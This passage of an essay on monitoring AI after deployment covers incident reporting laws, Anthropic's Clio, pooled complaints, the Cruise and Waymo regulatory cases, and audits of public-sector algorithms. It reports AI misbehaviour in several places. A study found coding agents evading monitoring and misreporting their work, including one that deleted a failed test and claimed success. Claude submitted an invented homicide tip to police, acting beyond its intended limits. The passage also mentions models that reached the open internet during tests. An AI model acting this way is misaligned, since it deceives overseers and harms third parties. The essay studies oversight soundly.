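| How people use a product | The product's developer, and often the host | Researchers, if users donate conversations or the company publishes totals | What happens after the conversation ends |
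| What harm follows | Victims, hospitals, courts and statistical offices, each with a part | Anyone, once somebody publishes it | Whether the AI system caused the harm |

Suppose several firms sell CV-screening software built on the same model. The model host's records would show that all of them are customers. The firms' logs would show which CVs the software ranked low, and employment statistics might show that one group of graduates was taking longer to find work. Each record proves little by itself, but together they could show that one model was screening out the same people across a whole market, which no single employer could discover.

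Stein and colleagues want governments to make these links, because a government can compel companies to supply data. They also list drawbacks. Competitors could use figures on usage by industry to find gaps in the market. A company that has to report how much misuse it catches has a reason to catch less. If reporting is voluntary, officials will hear most from the companies most willing to talk, which may not be the ones they need to worry about.

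Experience in other industries suggests that collecting data is not enough. Stein and colleagues cite research finding that incident reporting in hospitals works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action. Accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

### Analysing conversations privately

A chatbot company has an enormous record of how people use its product, but much of it is private. Anthropic's answer was Clio, a system it described in 2024, which summarises conversations in bulk so that analysts don't have to read them:

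1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together.
3. A method called k-means sorts the summaries into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
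4. Anthropic's model Claude writes a label for each group.
5. Clio removes groups so small that they might identify someone, and analysts study the labels and sizes of the rest.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) notes that Clio is meant to find "unknown unknowns". This is its main advantage over a keyword search, which finds only what somebody thought to look for.

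The privacy rule that makes Clio acceptable also limits what it can find. If Clio dropped every group with fewer than 1,000 conversations from a batch of a million, a problem in one conversation out of 2,000 would never appear as a group of its own. A group's topic also doesn't show whether the conversations caused harm. For example, a large group labelled "advice about medication" doesn't show whether the advice was good or what people did after reading it. Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, which sorts conversations by the kind of work they involve. The index can show that people use Claude to write code, but not whether their employers then hired fewer programmers.

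Outsiders can do similar work only with the conversations they can get. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from the research lab Transluce's own use. Agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severely overstated their success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests.

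Two per cent is about 170 sessions for each behaviour, enough to show that the problem is real. The rate among programmers in general may be different, because people who agree to share their sessions may differ from those who don't, and may behave differently when they know others will look.

### Incident databases and reporting laws

Public incident databases start with a reported harm and trace it back to the AI system involved. The AI Incident Database publishes cases that people submit, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories about AI. These databases can show that a kind of harm has happened at least once. Dai and colleagues point out that they mostly record news events, so counting entries measures news coverage more than it measures harm.

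A database of this kind might give Robodebt one entry, the same as a single embarrassing chatbot reply. The databases also lack incident rates, because their editors seldom know how many people used each system. A hundred incidents would be alarming for a system with a thousand users, but much less so for one with a hundred million.

Newspapers also can't report harms they don't know about, so some governments now require developers to disclose serious incidents. In the EU's AI Act, Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national regulators. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

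California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower scope. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, who must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An incident counts if:

- someone dies or suffers injury because the developer lost control of a model, or because somebody stole or tampered with its weights
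- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
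| Article 73 | A death | 10 days |
| Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

It is too early to say whether either law works. The EU has delayed its duties for high-risk systems, including impact assessments, until 2 August 2028 for some types of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under a separate duty in Article 55. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

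Each deadline starts when the company learns of the incident, so a company that seldom checks its logs will have fewer incidents to report. Strict deadlines therefore do little unless the law also requires companies to look for incidents, as Article 72 is supposed to.

Agents cause a further problem because they can fail through a series of small mistakes, none of which is an incident in the legal sense. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. They argue that occasional checks by a regulator don't suit a system that keeps acting between them. This seems right, although continuous checking would require the regulator or the company to watch a lot of harmless activity.

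### Pooling reports from individuals

People often know that a system has treated them badly before its developer does. When OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, users' complaints spread quickly because the problem was funny and affected almost everyone. A fault that affected a few hundred loan applicants would have attracted much less attention.

Dai and colleagues propose a permanent channel for such complaints, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People report bad experiences with one system to an administrator, who pools the reports over time and acts on any patterns. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. In a hospital, for example, doctors' reports might show that an AI scribe tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule, even if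 no single doctor sees enough errors to notice the pattern.

The United States already collects reports about vaccines in this way. Officials compare the number of reports of each side effect with the number they would expect, and investigate if it is unusually high. After COVID-19 vaccination, one such pattern appeared for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

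Pooled reports are difficult to interpret because nobody knows what share of harmed people complain. The expected number of reports from a group is:

reports = people × rate of harm × share of harmed people who report it

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and 100 of them report that its algorithm treated them unfairly. A minority group makes up 2,000 of the applicants and sends 40 of the reports, or 2 for every 100 applicants. The other 8,000 applicants send 60 reports, or 0.75 for every 100. The minority group's reporting rate is about 2.7 times that of the other applicants.

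If harmed people in both groups are equally likely to complain, the algorithm harms members of the minority group 2.7 times as often. If harmed members of the minority group are twice as likely to complain, perhaps because a local charity helps them, the true ratio is about 1.3. Complaint rates would explain the whole difference only if harmed members of the minority group were 2.7 times as likely to complain. The reports alone can't show how much of the difference is real, but they give the bank good reason to check by examining a random sample of decisions from each group.

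Even informal reports can reveal a gradual change. Dai and colleagues cite a study which found that posts on a ChatGPT forum about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone tracking the forum could have seen this almost as it happened, nearly a year before the flattering update. The posts can't show how common such use was among people who never post, or whether the new model caused the increase.

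Pooled reports miss harms that people don't know a system caused. After Freelancer.com launched its tool, a freelancer whose honest letter stopped winning replies had no reason to blame the tool. A child whom a risk model wrongly scored as safe cannot report the mistake either.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not discover this for 72 days.

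In an automated test, the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. In the form, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description. It left the name and contact details blank.

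Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), though Anthropic's own account gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Almost all of that time passed before Anthropic found the tip. A law requiring a report within 15 days of discovery would not have shortened the delay, because Anthropic told the police within ten. SB 53 would probably not have applied anyway, because nobody was hurt and the model was not deceiving its developer.

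The police could also have noticed the tip in their own records. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records marked it as spam and that it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Filtering out the tip prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also left nobody with a reason to complain. A more convincing tip might have caused more damage and been discovered sooner.

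Anthropic has far too many logs for its staff to have found the tip quickly by reading them. In a separate investigation, it searched 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Software can search that many records, but someone first has to decide what to search for, and they might not think of an invented murder tip.

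Checking actions as they happen would be faster. A rule that stopped agents from submitting any form on a police or government website would have blocked this tip without anyone foreseeing its content. Anthropic has since built a tool that, in tests, blocked all the cases the company had described. That is a useful minimum, but weak evidence that the tool would block the next unexpected behaviour, since Anthropic already knew about those cases. The company has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

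Stein and colleagues suggest that agents should also identify themselves and their developer. If the form had carried such a label and the police had looked at it, they would have known whom to contact on the day the tip arrived. Labels would not help with an agent whose operator wanted to hide, but Anthropic did not want to.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and other cases into four categories and says that the ones identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". That description is probably fair for the police tip. Outsiders can't check it for the other cases because Anthropic withheld details to protect the organisations involved, partly at their request.

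### Why the cause of job losses is hard to find

Once Anthropic found the police tip, it could see from its logs which model had sent the tip. Finding the cause of a change in the labour market is much harder.

In a hypothetical case, an economist estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, while employment in the rest of the economy has grown, and the economist wants to know whether AI is the cause.

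The economist's figure of 1.5 million is the number of white-collar jobs there would be if the earlier trend had continued, minus the number that exist. Estimates of this kind are sensitive to the assumed trend. Starting from 50 million such jobs before the pandemic, growth of 1% a year for seven years would give 53.6 million now, while growth of 0.6% a year would give 52.1 million. Changing the assumed growth rate by less than half a percentage point therefore changes the result by 1.5 million jobs, as much as the whole estimated gap.

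The fall since April 2023 would be stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on a trend. If other employment grew over the same period, something probably affected white-collar work in particular. AI would be a plausible cause, since it is better at office work than at plumbing or nursing, but there would be others. Many technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and may have been correcting for it. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, making it more expensive for companies to expand, and some employers moved office work abroad.

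The dates would also count against AI as the only cause. GPT-4 had been out for about a month in April 2023, and few companies could have replaced staff with it by then. AI might explain more of the later decline, because by then the models were much better and more companies used them. Some managers might also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work eventually, so AI could affect employment before anyone used it for the job.

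Several kinds of data would help separate these causes:

- The date on which each company adopted AI, and for which tasks, matched to its hiring records. If AI is responsible, hiring should slow more at companies that adopted it early than at similar companies that adopted it late.
- Hiring in white-collar jobs that AI does well and in those it does badly, within the same industry. Higher interest rates should affect both.
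- Each company's output. If output held up with fewer staff, automation is more likely. If it fell as well, weak demand is more likely.
- Hiring at the same companies' foreign offices, which would show whether jobs had moved.

None of these comparisons would be perfect. A company in trouble might adopt AI because it already planned to hire fewer people, which would make AI look responsible for the earlier decision. The comparisons would still be far more informative than a national total.

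The US Census Bureau already surveys businesses about their use of AI, but the companies that host the models have the most detailed records. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask those companies for data on usage by industry and region. Incident databases and individual reports cannot replace this data, because someone who was never hired usually cannot know that a job would have existed without AI.

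### Unwatched systems in welfare and health

Economists have employment statistics to study, but for many systems that public bodies use to make decisions about people, hardly anyone outside the institution is collecting evidence.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that governments' new AI safety institutes have the wrong focus. The institutes test frontier models for future dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. According to the paper, none of them has a mandate to monitor systems already in use, such as those that allocate welfare or score children's risk of harm.

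The problem is worst in the Global South. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments published in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The two counts can't be used to calculate a rate of coverage because they cover different regions, some of the audits examined commercial products, and nobody knows how many of the 234 algorithms are still in use, which is itself a bad sign.

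An audit by the organisation Eticas shows what can go unnoticed. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children every month so that local offices could decide whom to help first. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of harm, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. Its developers chose this target because it was the easiest to predict. A child who suffered serious abuse but never came to the agency's attention would not count as a case.

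The model's headline accuracy figure was 0.94, which means that if someone picked one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model would give the first a higher score 94% of the time. It does not mean that 94% of the model's alerts were right. About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated. The model issued alerts for the top 5% of scores, and these included 73% of the separated children. Out of 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000, including 219 of the 300 who would be separated. Only about one alert in 23 would concern a child who was later separated, and 81 separated children would get no alert.

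Some of the other flagged children may well have needed help. But a caseworker who believed the model was "94% accurate" would trust it far too much, especially when it gave no alert. The model also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Eticas assumes that the model is still in use.

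Another Eticas audit did become public. It examined Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital system that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the system's warnings about men were correct, but only 39% of its warnings about women were. It also missed a larger share of the young women in danger than of the young men. Hospitals could act on a finding like this, for example by telling staff about the gap and recalibrating the system. The data came from 2,874 records at one hospital, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

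In the institutes' defence, testing whether a frontier model can break into a company's network takes rare skills, and the average institute has a budget of about $10 million and a few dozen staff, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. An institute that size could not also inspect hundreds of welfare and hospital systems. Health regulators, courts and national auditors may be better placed to do so, since they know the services and can often demand records. In Buenos Aires, for instance, a court ordered technical examinations of the city's facial recognition system, which was restricted to searching for people on a list of fugitives. The examinations showed that it had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the system was declared unconstitutional.

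This is a good reason not to give the whole job to the safety institutes, provided that someone else will do it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge that the institutes in richer countries have the same blind spot, but argue that those countries have other forms of scrutiny that much of the Global South lacks. They want development banks and charities to require independent evaluation of the AI systems they pay for. As auditors, they would benefit from such a rule, though that doesn't make it a bad idea. An international funder prompted their child-welfare audit, but the public never saw the results, which suggests that the rule would also have to require publication.

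## What does an institution need to do this work?

An institution needs expert staff, access to systems and data, the legal power to stop a deployment, independence from those who benefit from it, and enough time. If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. California's driverless car regulator had the power to take a company's whole fleet off the road, but in 2023 it depended on the company to find out what had happened in a serious crash.

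### California's permits

California has let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a safety driver since 2014 and without one since 2018. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each of three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which lets a company charge passengers. The Public Utilities Commission also has to authorise passenger services, so the two agencies' responsibilities overlap, as San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) points out.

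This is a staged release in law, but for eight years the rules set no minimum amount of testing before a company could move to the next stage. The DMV rewrote them in April 2026. The main changes for ordinary cars, drawn from the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), were:

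| | 2018 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before the next permit | No set distance | 50,000 test miles at each stage, and a structured safety case |
| Crash reports to the state | Required only during testing | Required at every stage |
| Cars stuck in traffic | No report | A report on each one, including how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle |
| What the DMV can do | Suspend or revoke a permit | Also limit fleet size, area, type of road, hours or weather |

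The old reporting rules were backwards, because companies had to tell the state less once they were carrying the public. Companies kept reporting crashes, which federal rules required anyway, but the DMV learned about stuck cars only from news reports and social media. Some of those cars had blocked traffic for hours. San Francisco had better information because residents had been calling 911 about the cars. In January 2023 the county's transport authority cited those calls when it asked the Public Utilities Commission to refuse Waymo, Google's sister company, permission to operate commercially throughout the city.

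The DMV's powers were also too blunt. In August 2023 the Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV only had the power to end the service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Under the 2018 rules it took action against only two companies, Cruise and a smaller firm called Pony.ai.

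### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise said a mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

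The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the day after the accident in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission. Cruise staff were discussing the dragging in messages by 3:45 am, and it came up again in two leadership meetings before 7 am, which 109 people attended in total. At 11:30 am Cruise briefed the DMV, planning to play a 45-second video of the accident and answer any questions. A poor internet connection probably froze or blanked out the video at the crucial part, and some officials looked away in shock at the pedestrian's injuries. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the officials left without knowing about it.

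That afternoon, city transport, police and fire officials saw the same video over a good connection. They had Cruise replay it, perhaps half a dozen times, and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise's staff said it had. Two of the four employees in the meeting had never seen the full video before.

The California DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, and Cruise did not send it the full video until ten days after the briefing. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several legal grounds, including that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later abandoned the robotaxi service.

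Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent the full video to the federal road safety regulator the day after the crash, which counts in its favour. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

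Cruise's written reports to the federal regulator, one day and ten days after the crash, left out the dragging. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving the regulator a false record with intent to influence its investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more generous conclusion.

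More expertise might have helped the DMV a little. Three people recalled that Cruise's staff may have briefly mentioned a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe stop. A specialist might have realised from this that the car had tried to pull over, and might then have asked what happened to the pedestrian. But it was Cruise's job to explain plainly what the car had done, and a specialist could also have missed a passing phrase.

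Direct access to data would have helped much more. If the rules had required Cruise to upload the full video and sensor records within a day, it would not have mattered what its staff said or how good the connection was. The 2026 rules partly address this. Since 1 July, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice, which the company must answer within 72 hours, and the DMV can demand information about risky behaviour, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). A power to request information works much better when companies must also send the most important records automatically, because a regulator may not know there is anything to ask about, as the DMV did not in 2023.

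The police notices carry no large penalty. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, says in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that counting its violations might be enough to change its behaviour.

### Waymo's freeway ban

The DMV has since used its narrower powers against Waymo, which appears to be the only company still permitted to deploy driverless cars in California. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, six days after three of them drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. A driver's video of that incident became popular on social media (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"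 warning*). Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order did not apply. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV would have had to choose between suspending the whole service and negotiating a voluntary limit, as it did with Cruise.

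Waymo reports that in more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so some of those miles were driven by a system it no longer uses.

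Even if the figures are right, the DMV's decision was reasonable. An average over mostly uneventful miles gives little information about how a car will behave around road workers, and Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone also doesn't show up in crash statistics.

The ban came after an earlier attempt to fix the same problem had failed. After similar incidents in May, the DMV imposed a restriction and Waymo made changes, then gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The cars kept entering construction zones. Either the changes did not work or nobody had tested them thoroughly enough before the rides resumed. To have the new ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and most of the evidence will presumably come from Waymo.

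Driverless cars are also unusually easy for outsiders to monitor, because they make their mistakes on public roads, where bystanders can film them. Outsiders have much less chance to observe a welfare model scoring an application or an AI agent working inside its developer's network, so an institution that oversees those systems needs better access to data than the DMV had.

### Access to test, and people who know how

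Some institutions give up the access they need for this work when they sign a vendor's contract. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school with its own experts on AI governance that nearly licensed a new AI platform under terms banning any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. The vendor may have included the clause in every contract by default, in which case other customers probably signed it.

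US federal agencies have some protection against such clauses. White House budget office memos from 2025 require them to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions, monitor it, and keep a contractual right to test it. Someone in the agency who is independent of the project must also review each impact assessment.

Access is harder to arrange where the work is secret. Pozniak and Sania argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) that governments have limited ability to examine the systems they use in diplomacy and security, and can become dependent on the vendor. Neither governments nor vendors have much reason to publish failures. Pozniak and Sania searched 79,954 research records, mostly titles and abstracts, and found only 12 relevant papers. Classified evaluations would not appear in such a search, so the count measures only public knowledge.

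Access does not help much without people who can design a good test. Ho and colleagues point out that four common methods (benchmarks, adversarial testing, impact assessments and audits) cannot establish whether a system improves anything, because none has a control group. A hospital could learn from a benchmark that a tool diagnoses accurately and still not know whether its patients do better. To find out, it needs staff who can run a randomised trial like the ones on child protection, and managers willing to wait for the result.

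Different testers can also reach different conclusions about the same system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, ran a pilot evaluation of seven AI applications with 51 adversarial testers, 19 ordinary users and a group of expert annotators. For one application, the ordinary users rated the risk of invalid output at 5.00 out of 10 and the experts rated it at 3.58. For another, the experts rated it at 3.52 and the adversarial testers at 2.24. If an institution could afford only one kind of tester, its result would have depended on which kind it chose.

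### Britain, the United States and the European Union

The three best-known public bodies that oversee frontier models each lack something important. Britain's AI Security Institute can run difficult tests, as its December results on OpenAI's models showed, but it has no legal power to demand a model or block a release. Its access to models depends on developers and also on the US government, as the Trump administration's temporary request to withhold models made clear.

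The US body has access to the leading developers but an unstable mandate. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to competitiveness and national security. Mass layoffs at its parent agency, which ran the pilot evaluation, had earlier threatened its staffing. Ho and colleagues report that the centre continued to hire and to evaluate foreign models, but found no public evidence that it was continuing the broader work the pilot had begun. The centre has also continued to examine American models, testing GPT-5.6 in 2026. But its work, like the review under Executive Order 14409, rests largely on executive decisions that another administration could reverse.

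The European Commission, which includes the EU's AI Office, has the strongest legal position because the AI Act gives it powers over general-purpose models. New leaders cannot remove those powers by memo, though the digital omnibus shows that lawmakers can still delay parts of the Act. The Commission has barely begun to use its powers, so nobody yet knows whether it has the staff to use them well.

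Money limits all such bodies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that AI safety institutes have an average budget of about $10 million, which may be enough to test a few models in depth, but not to follow what happens to hundreds of millions of users afterwards.

Even a regulator with a stable mandate can be slow to write rules. The DMV issued draft rules in August 2024, a year after Cruise's cars began blocking emergency crews, and finished them 20 months later. It spent part of that time on two further rounds of revision after a public hearing. Consultation probably improved the rules, but the DMV had to rely on its old powers in the meantime.

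### Governments as users of AI

Governments also have to oversee their own use of AI, where independence is the weakest point. US federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. They classed more than a tenth as affecting people's rights or safety. In January 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, its internal watchdog, found that the department had appointed a chief AI officer and set up working groups but had no plan for carrying out its AI strategy.

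The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 is an older example of how self-assessment can go wrong. It requires agencies to set goals, measure their progress and publish the results. Some agencies used it for serious planning. But the law linked measurements to budgets, and critics found that agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet. Congress amended the law in 2010 to encourage managers to use the results, but later Government Accountability Office surveys still found that only a minority of programmes had been evaluated in recent years.

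Ho and colleagues give the example of the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits and aims to cut the time for a first decision on a claim to 215 days, partly through automation. The agency also has an accuracy goal, but it measures only total overpayments and underpayments. If an automated tool sped up decisions by wrongly rejecting people with unusual illnesses, the agency could meet its speed target while the accuracy figure might barely change. To catch such errors, someone outside the team responsible for speed would need to check a sample of the tool's decisions.

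### Can this capacity be measured?

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI. They adapted it from research on natural disasters and other shocks. Their prototype covers two dangers, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and sorts indicators into three categories:

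- Vulnerability: conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on online services or a shortage of hospital beds.
- Coping capacity: what a country can use straight after an attack, such as emergency services, stocks of medicine and people who can repair computer systems.
- Adaptive capacity: longer-term measures that reduce the danger, such as security standards, training and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

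When Gandhi and colleagues assessed Australia, they found conflicting results for cybersecurity. An international index put Australia in its top tier. But only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024, and about 30% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of about 20%. The index may count policies that exist on paper, while the 15% figure measures whether government bodies follow them.

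Other indicators are only rough substitutes. The number of programmers on GitHub stands in for the number of security professionals, though most programmers are not trained to defend a network. For one entry, the AI model Claude graded Australia's plan for chemical and biological emergencies against a NATO standard and gave it a B-minus.

The framework allows for an overall score, but Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate one, and this was probably wise. Suppose two countries have these scores out of 100, where a higher score always means better prepared:

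| | Low vulnerability | Coping | Adaptive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Country B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

The countries tie with equal weights. B leads by 62.5 to 55 if coping counts double, and A leads by 65 to 57.5 if low vulnerability counts double. Without evidence on which category matters more, the ranking depends on who picks the weights.

Nobody has shown that the framework predicts anything. Testing it would require scoring many countries before a series of attacks and then comparing the damage. Gandhi and colleagues had neither other countries' scores nor a defined standard of adequate preparation, so they could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough. The exercise did produce a useful list of weaknesses, including small medical stockpiles and a lack of screening for synthetic DNA.

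It also measures how prepared a whole society is for an attack, rather than a regulator's ability to oversee a product. Emotional dependence on chatbots, for instance, appears only as a possible later addition. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests measuring governments more broadly, including the openness of their institutions, the rule of law and the freedom of the press. This would cover the role of journalists and courts, which did much to expose the failures described in earlier sections and which the Australian indicators largely miss.

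Chatham House also recommends an audit before a system is built, to check whether the organisation deploying it can monitor it and respond to unexpected effects. Such an audit is probably more useful than a national score because it concerns a particular decision. Robodebt's planners could hardly have passed an honest audit, because their plan depended on having few staff to check the debts.

The most convincing audit would include a drill, in which an auditor could report a fictitious fault and time how long the report took to reach someone with the power to switch the system off. New York's state auditors tested a helpline in a similar way, using sample complaints. A drill tests only the cases its designers think of, but a good result is harder to fake than written records.

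### Who can stop a launch inside a company?

Companies need the same five things as regulators, and Cruise lacked several of them. Quinn Emanuel found "no captain of the ship" after the collision. The chief legal officer and the head of government affairs went into briefings without knowing about the dragging, although more than 100 colleagues had been told. The authority to halt the service that morning would have achieved little in either's hands, because neither knew the most important fact.

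Cruise later created the post of chief safety officer. Quinn Emanuel recommended a small team of lawyers, engineers and safety staff to deal with regulators. The team would report directly to the chief executive, under the board's oversight. Such a team should prevent the confusion of October 2023, but it might not be able to stop a launch the chief executive wanted, because its members would depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

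After an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch. That promise means more if the person who makes the final decision is not also responsible for increasing daily use.

A company could let a safety chief stop a launch without anyone's approval, and allow only the board to reverse the decision, in writing. The board should also set the safety chief's pay and decide on any dismissal. A safety chief may stop too many launches, because they will get the blame for a harmful one but little credit for a useful one. Letting the board overrule the decision limits that problem, and the written record would give a regulator something specific to ask for after an accident.

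A board answers to owners who profit from launches. Waymo paused freeway rides outside California, which suggests that companies sometimes go further than the law requires, but it did so only after a regulator had acted.

### Does oversight slow useful services and favour large firms?

Delay can hurt people when the new service is safer than the old one. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. If a rule kept those cars off the road for a year and people drove the same distance instead, there would be 82 more injury crashes for every 18 the cars would have had. The people injured during the delay would be easy to overlook, like the children whom an unused risk score might have protected.

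The number of companies permitted to test self-driving cars in California with a safety driver has also fallen, from a peak of 58 to 36. This is weak evidence against the new rules, which had been in force for only about six weeks when the Assembly committee published the figure. Investors may have lost patience, or the technology may have been harder than companies expected. Cruise lost its place because of a crash and its conduct afterwards.

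The testing requirement is a small burden for a large company. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish 50,000 miles in 50 days. A start-up with two cars would need 250 days and have to pay for much the same safety case and emergency phone line from a far smaller budget. The objection that the rule favors large firms therefore has some merit, even though the rule treats every company alike. Government purchasing can have a similar effect, since Pozniak and Sania note that procurement procedures may be hard for new suppliers to satisfy.

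A regulator could reduce this burden by requiring less of a company that wants to run a few cars in a small area, and more as its fleet grows. It should still require equally strong evidence that the cars are safe, because a small company's car can injure a pedestrian as badly as a large company's can.

Better regulators can also allow more. California's 2026 rules added new duties but ended the state's ban on heavy driverless trucks, requiring 500,000 test miles at each stage. Because the DMV could now bar Waymo from freeways alone, passengers kept a service they might have lost entirely under the old rules.

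## Does governance matter as much as technical alignment?

Governance competence is as necessary as technical alignment, because some harms come from systems that do exactly what their users want. "As much as" could also mean that better governance would prevent as much harm as better alignment, or that it deserves as much of any additional AI safety funding. Neither claim follows from necessity, and the arguments for governance support both much less well.

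### Obedient systems that harm people

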